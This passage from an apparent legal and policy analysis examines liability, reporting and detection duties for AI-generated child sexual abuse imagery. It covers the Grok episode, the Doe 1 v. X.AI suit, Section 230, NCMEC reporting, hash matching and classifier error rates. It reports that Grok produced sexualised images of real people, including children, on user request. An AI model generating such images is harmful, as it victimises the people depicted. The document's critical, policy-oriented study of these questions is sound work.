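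The dispute is about who provides a generated image. A company can argue that the user does, because the user chooses the photograph and the instruction, and the generator only carries out the instruction, as photo-editing software does. Plaintiffs reply that the company's model composes the picture. Their argument is strongest for a morphed image. The user uploaded an innocent photograph and typed only a few words, so the model supplied the sexual content that makes the result illegal. Since partial responsibility is enough, the plaintiffs' reading of the statute seems better. It would still protect a website that merely hosts pictures people made elsewhere.

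Section 230 also affects which claims lawyers choose. It does not limit federal criminal prosecutions, and since 2018 it has exempted some civil sex trafficking claims. That exemption probably explains why plaintiffs in generator cases sometimes claim that the company benefited from a trafficking venture, even though trafficking is not the most natural description of what happened to them.

Plaintiffs can also try to base their claims on the company's own conduct. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, allowed part of a lawsuit by two abuse victims against Twitter to proceed. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *9th Circuit Court Rules X (Twitter) Does Not Have Full Section 230* (2025) reports that section 230 did not protect the company from certain product-liability and negligence claims about its reporting system. Other people had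 made and posted those images, so if a defective-design claim can proceed against Twitter, one should be easier to bring against a company whose own software made the picture.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Most of the major lawsuits arose from a few weeks when a very large number of people used the same generator, Grok. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that Grok had been part of X since December 2024, at first for paying subscribers. Users could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok would post the result as a public reply. In December 2025, xAI opened image generation to all X users. Many asked Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. The company restricted the feature on January 8.

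The most widely quoted estimates come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. It estimated from a sample of Grok's images that Grok produced three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which showed children. The second figure is less certain because it depends on a small part of the sample, the fewer than one in a hundred sexualised images that showed children.

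The estimate does not support the National Association of Attorneys General's description of all 23,000 images as CSAM. "Sexualised" is broader than the "sexually explicit conduct" that federal law requires, and many of the altered pictures showed people in bikinis. Some were probably illegal and others probably not, but nobody has published a reliable breakdown. Even if only a tenth met the legal definition, Grok would have produced about 200 illegal images of children a day.

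Indonesia, Malaysia and the UK were among the countries that quickly opened investigations, and some governments temporarily blocked the service. California's attorney general and European regulators also began inquiries. On January 23, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI, asking it to remove the images and suspend the users responsible. They also asked it to ensure that its new restrictions did not simply "place NCII creation behind a paywall".

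Victims began to sue in January. A proposed class action against xAI in San Jose claims defective design, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and misuse of a person's likeness, among other things, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Three of the four plaintiffs found altered pictures of themselves on X. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, though the altered pictures were not shared on X.

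Much of the early argument was about which court should hear these cases. X's terms of service send disputes to a federal district in northern Texas. The San Jose judge refused to transfer the case there or to pause it, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Another woman sued in New York over nude images made with Grok. In July 2026 a judge there refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas while she appealed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). A victim who has never used X is in a better position to resist a transfer, because she has not agreed to its terms.

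### Doe 1 v. X.AI

In the main case about children, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in a federal court in California on March 16, 2026. They alleged that somebody had used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of them into CSAM. According to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026), the complaint accuses xAI of having "made explicit content part of Grok's DNA" and contrasts the company with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, described the case as a possible test of section 230.

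In July the plaintiffs amended their complaint to add two more victims, who both allege that adults used Grok to alter childhood photographs of them. Jane Doe 4, now in her twenties, alleges that her stepfather made about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one picture of her at eleven and traded them online. Investigators reportedly told her that he chose Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other models. If she can prove that, it would help show that xAI's design made a difference. The photograph of Jane Doe 5 was from her eighth-grade graduation, when she was fourteen.

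The plaintiffs also added Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They now allege that the app used to make images of the three teenagers relied on Stability AI's models. The first complaint focused on Grok, so the plaintiffs will need good technical evidence of which model produced which pictures. Lieff Cabraser describes two proposed nationwide classes, one for each company. Both consist of people whose real images as minors were used to produce sexual material, so neither covers fully synthetic images.

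The case against Stability AI is different because the company released open-weight models that other developers built into apps, so it did not run the service or see the requests. Section 230 may matter less, because the claim is about the company's own model, not someone else's speech. Causation will probably be harder to prove, since an app developer and a criminal user both acted after the release. Under Minnesota's law, Stability AI would also have a good argument that it no longer "owns or controls" what other people have built.

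The plaintiffs' best answer is that Stability AI had already built a safer model. In November 2022, the company said it had filtered sexual content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 to limit the model's ability to produce CSAM. Some users called this censorship, and the complaint alleges that the company removed the stronger restrictions from its next release to win them back. The Michigan Public report cites university researchers who found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. This doesn't prove why the company changed its approach, but in a design-defect claim, version 2 is valuable evidence that a safer design was possible.

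Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong" and that it has "implemented robust safeguards". SpaceXAI did not respond to NPR, but in July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as the first of its kind. The suit is consistent with the company having safeguards, but it does not show that the company is free of blame, since a court can hold both the user and the company responsible for the same image. No court appears to have ruled yet in Doe 1 on section 230 or on whether either company's model was defective.

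## Duties to detect, report and remove

A company that is not liable for a user's abuse image may still have to act once it learns of the image. The law could require it to search for such images, report them, preserve them as evidence or remove them. US federal law requires companies to report and preserve the abuse images they know about, but not to search for them. It sets a deadline for removal only when the person shown, or someone acting for them, requests it.

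### What companies must report

Under section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of facts that point to certain crimes against children. Providers do not have to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such facts. This gives companies some incentive not to look, since a company that scans everything must report each such image it finds.

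A company that knowingly refuses to file a required report faces a fine. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, the maximum for a first failure is $850,000 if the company has at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 if it has fewer. Before 2024, the maximum was $150,000 for companies of any size.

A report also counts as a request to preserve its contents for a year, up from 90 days before 2024. Investigations can take that long. In *United States v. Johnson* (D.C. Cir. 2026), Google flagged a man's videos in October 2020 and police arrested him a year later.

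The law is much less strict about what a report contains. Since 2018, including details about the user and the image has been "at the sole discretion of the provider", so a company can comply by sending a report that police cannot use.

### Which fully synthetic images are covered

The duty to report applies to apparent violations of the main CSAM offences (sections 2251, 2251A, 2252, 2252A, 2252B and 2260) that involve "child pornography". In 2024 Congress added child sex trafficking and online enticement. Section 1466A, the obscenity offence that prosecutors used against Anderegg, is not on the list. *Reporting requirements of electronic communication service providers and remote computing service providers* included it in 2015, but Congress dropped it when it rewrote the list in the *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018*.

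Many fully synthetic images are still reportable. The federal definition of child pornography includes computer images "indistinguishable" from a real minor, so on the wording alone, a photorealistic picture of an invented child is an apparent violation of section 2252A. The Supreme Court's 2002 decision may protect the picture if it is not obscene. But a company looking at a realistic picture usually can't rule out a real child, and it would take a considerable risk by not reporting. Meta reported Anderegg's images in 2023, five years after section 1466A was removed from the list of reportable offenses.

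The definition of "indistinguishable" excludes cartoons, so a company that finds an obscene cartoon of an invented child has no duty to report it, although distributing the cartoon is a federal crime. The company may also have less legal protection if it reports the cartoon voluntarily. Federal law generally forbids providers to disclose their customers' communications, and the exception for reports to NCMEC refers to section 2258A, so it may not apply to an image that the section does not cover.

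| Duty in US federal law | What triggers it | Photorealistic image of an invented child | Cartoon of an invented child | Realistic morphed image of a recognisable child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Report | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence on the list | Yes, on the statute's wording | No | Yes, if it shows sexually explicit conduct |
| Preserve | Filing a required report | Yes, once reported | No | Yes, once reported |
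| Remove within 48 hours | A valid request from the person shown or their representative | No | No | Yes, if the image is intimate and on a platform the law covers |

### Outputs, prompts and training data

Congress wrote these rules with services such as email and file storage in mind. A "provider" is a company that offers an electronic communication service or, to the public, remote computer storage or processing. A company that hosts an image generator processes users' requests on remote computers, so it very probably qualifies. Someone who only publishes an open-weight model probably does not qualify.

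If a company learns that its generator has made a realistic abuse image for a user, it should report the image, because the user has apparently received or possessed CSAM. The duty to report does not depend on who or what made the image.

Requests are harder to classify because text alone is not a visual depiction, but the CSAM offences also punish attempts. A user who uploads a child's photograph and asks for a sexual scene has arguably attempted an offence, even if the generator refuses. Under the statute, a provider "may" report offences that are only planned or imminent, so companies can probably choose whether to report vaguer requests.

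The duty probably covers training data too. Before 2018 it applied to anyone who learned of an offence "while engaged in providing" a service, which suggests it was limited to material on the service itself. The current text refers instead to "a provider" and "any facts or circumstances". The D.C. Circuit describes the duty as concerning CSAM on a provider's platform, but its case did not involve training data. An AI company with a hosted product would be wise to report abuse photographs it finds in the data it collects, as Amazon, Google and OpenAI have done.

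### Hash matching

Companies that search voluntarily rely heavily on hash matching. A hash is a string of numbers and letters that software calculates from a file. At Google, a trained person first looks at an image or video and classifies it as CSAM. Google then stores the hash in a database, without the image or video itself, and compares it with the hashes of files that users upload.

Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the whole hash. Perceptual hashes can also match slightly altered copies, because they record how a picture looks, such as its pattern of light and dark areas. The company sets how much difference to allow, and a looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

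Hash matching works well against images that people share repeatedly. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies submitted that year were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over twenty years. NCMEC's analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, 78 companies were using the list, which held more than 12.1 million hashes.

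A newly generated image has no match on a hash list because nobody has classified it yet. Even if it shows a known victim, a new pose or background gives it a different hash. An edited picture may match if most of a known abuse photograph remains, but a child's face on a legal picture of an adult will not. Once somebody finds the new image and adds its hash to a list, other companies can block copies.

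### Why Congress does not order companies to search

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and usually requires police to get a warrant. It restricts private companies only when they act as agents of the government. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal regulations.

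If Congress ordered Google to scan every file, defendants could argue that Google had become the government's agent. Each scan might then count as a government search made without a warrant or any reason to suspect the user, and courts might exclude the evidence, which could make offenders harder to convict. Congress avoids this problem by letting companies decide whether to search and requiring them to report only what they find.

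Even voluntary scanning can cause difficulties, as the *Johnson* case shows. Stephen Johnson uploaded more than two hundred abuse videos to Google Drive. Google's software flagged them and sent nineteen reports to NCMEC, although nobody at Google had looked at his files. A detective opened three or four of the videos without a warrant.

The government relied on the private-search doctrine, which lets police repeat a private party's search as long as they learn nothing new. In the leading case, federal agents re-examined a package that FedEx employees had opened. The government argued that Google had in effect already seen Johnson's videos, because its staff had watched the matching videos in its database.

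Appeals courts disagree about this argument. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits accept it for exact matches, whereas the Second, Fourth and Ninth require a warrant even then. Google's tool also flags videos that are slightly modified or match only in part, so the D.C. Circuit could not tell whether Johnson's were exact copies. The judges knew of no court that had applied the doctrine to inexact matches, and they declined to do so.

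The judges assumed that the detective had needed a warrant but upheld Johnson's conviction. The detective had later applied for a warrant without using anything he had seen in the videos, and a magistrate judge had told him he did not need one. In a separate opinion, Judge Randolph argued that Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy, because Google's terms warned users that it looked for illegal content. He compared the software to a drug-sniffing dog.

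The court did not have to decide when a company becomes an agent of the government, because Google had chosen to scan. But the court's doubts about inexact matches suggest a problem for newly generated images. If a classifier flags a new picture and nobody at the company looks at it, no private person has seen either that picture or a matching one. Police would have little basis for relying on the private-search doctrine and would be wise to get a warrant.

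A law requiring companies to block certain requests to their image generators might raise a weaker Fourth Amendment objection, because the companies would be preventing images from being made rather than collecting evidence. This assumes they would not have to report their findings to the government.

### Removal within 48 hours

Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 has required platforms that mainly host user content to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. That person, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and explains that the person shown did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

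The Act covers realistic AI-made images only if they show an identifiable person. A girl whose classmates have posted a morphed picture of her can demand its removal. Nobody can make that request for a picture of an invented child, so the removal duty does not cover it, however realistic it is. The Act also may not cover a standalone generator that returns pictures only to the user who asked for them and does not host a forum.

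NCMEC runs a separate, voluntary service also called Take It Down. It creates hashes of sexual images that show people before they turned eighteen, including AI-made images, and gives the hashes to participating platforms. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions about more than 273,000 images and videos. NCMEC also sends its own removal notices to companies. In 2025 the companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove the material, somewhat longer than the Act now allows for a request from the person shown.

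### Britain's broader duties

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 places wider duties on search engines and on services where users share content. They must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering CSAM, and remove it quickly once they know about it. The Act relies on definitions in criminal law, so these duties cover realistic pictures of invented children as well as prohibited drawings, and a platform does not have to find out whether a child exists before it removes a picture.

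Ofcom, the regulator, recommends hash matching for certain large or high-risk services. The Act lets Ofcom order a company to use approved technology to find CSAM, including in private messages. This comes much closer to compulsory scanning than anything in US federal law. Critics object that a company could not scan end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, without weakening their protection. The Act also provides for companies to report CSAM to the National Crime Agency.

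The Act, as passed in 2023, did not fit generators well. It covers a service on which users share generated pictures, but a service that returns a picture only to the person who requested it is harder to classify, even though it might produce illegal images.

### The European Union's temporary rules

EU law does not require companies to scan private messages for CSAM. Its privacy rules would normally prevent messaging services from doing so even voluntarily, so companies have relied on temporary exemptions. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), members voted 311 to 228 in March 2026 against extending the exemption. It expired on April 3, leaving companies without a specific legal basis for scanning.

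In July, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a new exemption in *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). The CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that it lasts until April 3, 2028. The exemption does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages.

Negotiations on a permanent law have continued since the European Commission's 2022 proposal, which would have allowed compulsory scanning even of encrypted messages. As of December 1, 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about what companies could look for voluntarily. At least nine governments wanted to allow searches for known images, new images and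 grooming. Parliament wanted to allow searches only for known images, among specific users and with advance approval. It was also willing to consider compulsory detection orders if they targeted specific people and included safeguards. The next round of talks was due on December 8.

Parliament's position would let companies look for copies of a generated image that somebody had already identified, but not for new generated images. The governments' broader position would allow companies to look for new ones too, but this requires technology that makes more mistakes than matching exact copies. Supporters of a broader law point out how much material companies miss. Spain's representative told the other governments that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. But Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* describes an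 open letter in which more than 800 scientists and researchers questioned the reliability of the proposed detection technology.

### Classifiers and small error rates

Classifiers can find new images, but even a low error rate can produce many mistakes when nearly all the pictures they scan are innocent.

Suppose a generator makes 10 million pictures a day, 100 of which are CSAM, and a classifier catches 90% of the illegal pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legal ones. Each day it would correctly flag 90 pictures and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be right. At thirty seconds per flag, human review would take about 84 hours of work a day. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.001% would leave about 100 wrong flags a day, and almost half of all flags would then be right.

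The numbers above are invented, but Amazon's 2025 transparency report gives a real example of the same problem with hash matching. The company scanned billions of publicly available items for AI training, flagged 1,098,047 as possible CSAM, and reported all of them to NCMEC before anyone had checked them. Human reviewers later found that 4,376 were CSAM, so 99.60% of the flags were wrong. If Amazon scanned five billion items, it wrongly flagged only about 0.02% of the innocent ones. Amazon withdrew the false reports and says it has since substantially reduced its false-positive rate.

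An error rate is hard to interpret unless the company says what the rate measures. The figure "99.60% false positives" is the share of Amazon's flags that were wrong, while a classifier's advertised false-positive rate is usually the share of innocent pictures it flags. Neither number measures how many illegal images the system missed. To estimate that, a company would have to check a sample of the pictures it had not flagged.

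Blocking a doubtful picture does little harm, but a company should have stronger evidence before sending a report that could lead police to an innocent person. Human review helps and also strengthens the government's position under the private-search doctrine, but it exposes staff to disturbing images.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

Amazon embeds an invisible watermark in every picture its own image models generate and offers a tool to detect it. By default, the models also attach content credentials, a signed record of how a file was made, using a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

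Such marks could save investigators from searching for a child who does not exist, although a marked picture may still show a real one.

Companies often don't say that a file is AI-generated when they report it, although NCMEC's reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, its staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while companies labelled just over 11,000. NCMEC staff must therefore identify much of the synthetic material themselves. The gap does not prove that the companies' software failed, since some companies may have recognised the files and not used the option.

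### AI-related reports in 2025

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025. NCMEC originally counted 1.5 million connected to generative AI. More than 1.1 million of these came from Amazon AI Services and contained no actionable information about an offender or victim. NCMEC later changed the total on its generative AI page to more than 400,000. It does not explain the change there, but the difference closely matches the number of reports Amazon withdrew.

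| AI-related reports in 2025, later NCMEC count | Number |
|---|---|
| CSAM found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file and typing a request | more than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without a typed request | more than 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI in child exploitation, such as chats | more than 3,000 |
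| Role of AI unclear | more than 200,000 |

NCMEC could not tell how AI was involved in about half the remaining reports. Where it could, about three-quarters of the reports concerned people using AI with an existing CSAM file. Only about 7,000 concerned people generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM. That figure may be low partly because known files are easier to detect than new images. Providers may also never learn of people who run an open-weight model at home.

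NCMEC has not published a count of how many of the 400,000 reports were actionable. It names companies that filed at least 100 reports of any kind in 2025 and failed to give enough information in more than half of them to work out where the offence took place. The list includes Amazon AI Services, xAI, Invoke AI and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. NCMEC says reports from Amazon and xAI improved significantly in early 2026.

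The reporting form has added to the confusion because, Pfefferkorn found, companies tick the same "Generative AI" box for abuse photographs in training data, typed requests, uploads and generated images. Amazon AI Services went from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025, and the public did not learn what they were until January 2026. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports had not included even the file or its hash. The failure is harder to excuse because Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, as The Star reports. NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of modernising its reporting system to allow more detailed reports, but that it still depended on what companies chose to tell it.

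The published categories also don't separate fully synthetic images from morphed ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that Childlight recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and images that combine real and synthetic material. A company could not always choose the right category, because it may not know whether a face its model generated from a text prompt belongs to a real child. But it usually knows whether the user uploaded a photograph, and could include that in every report.
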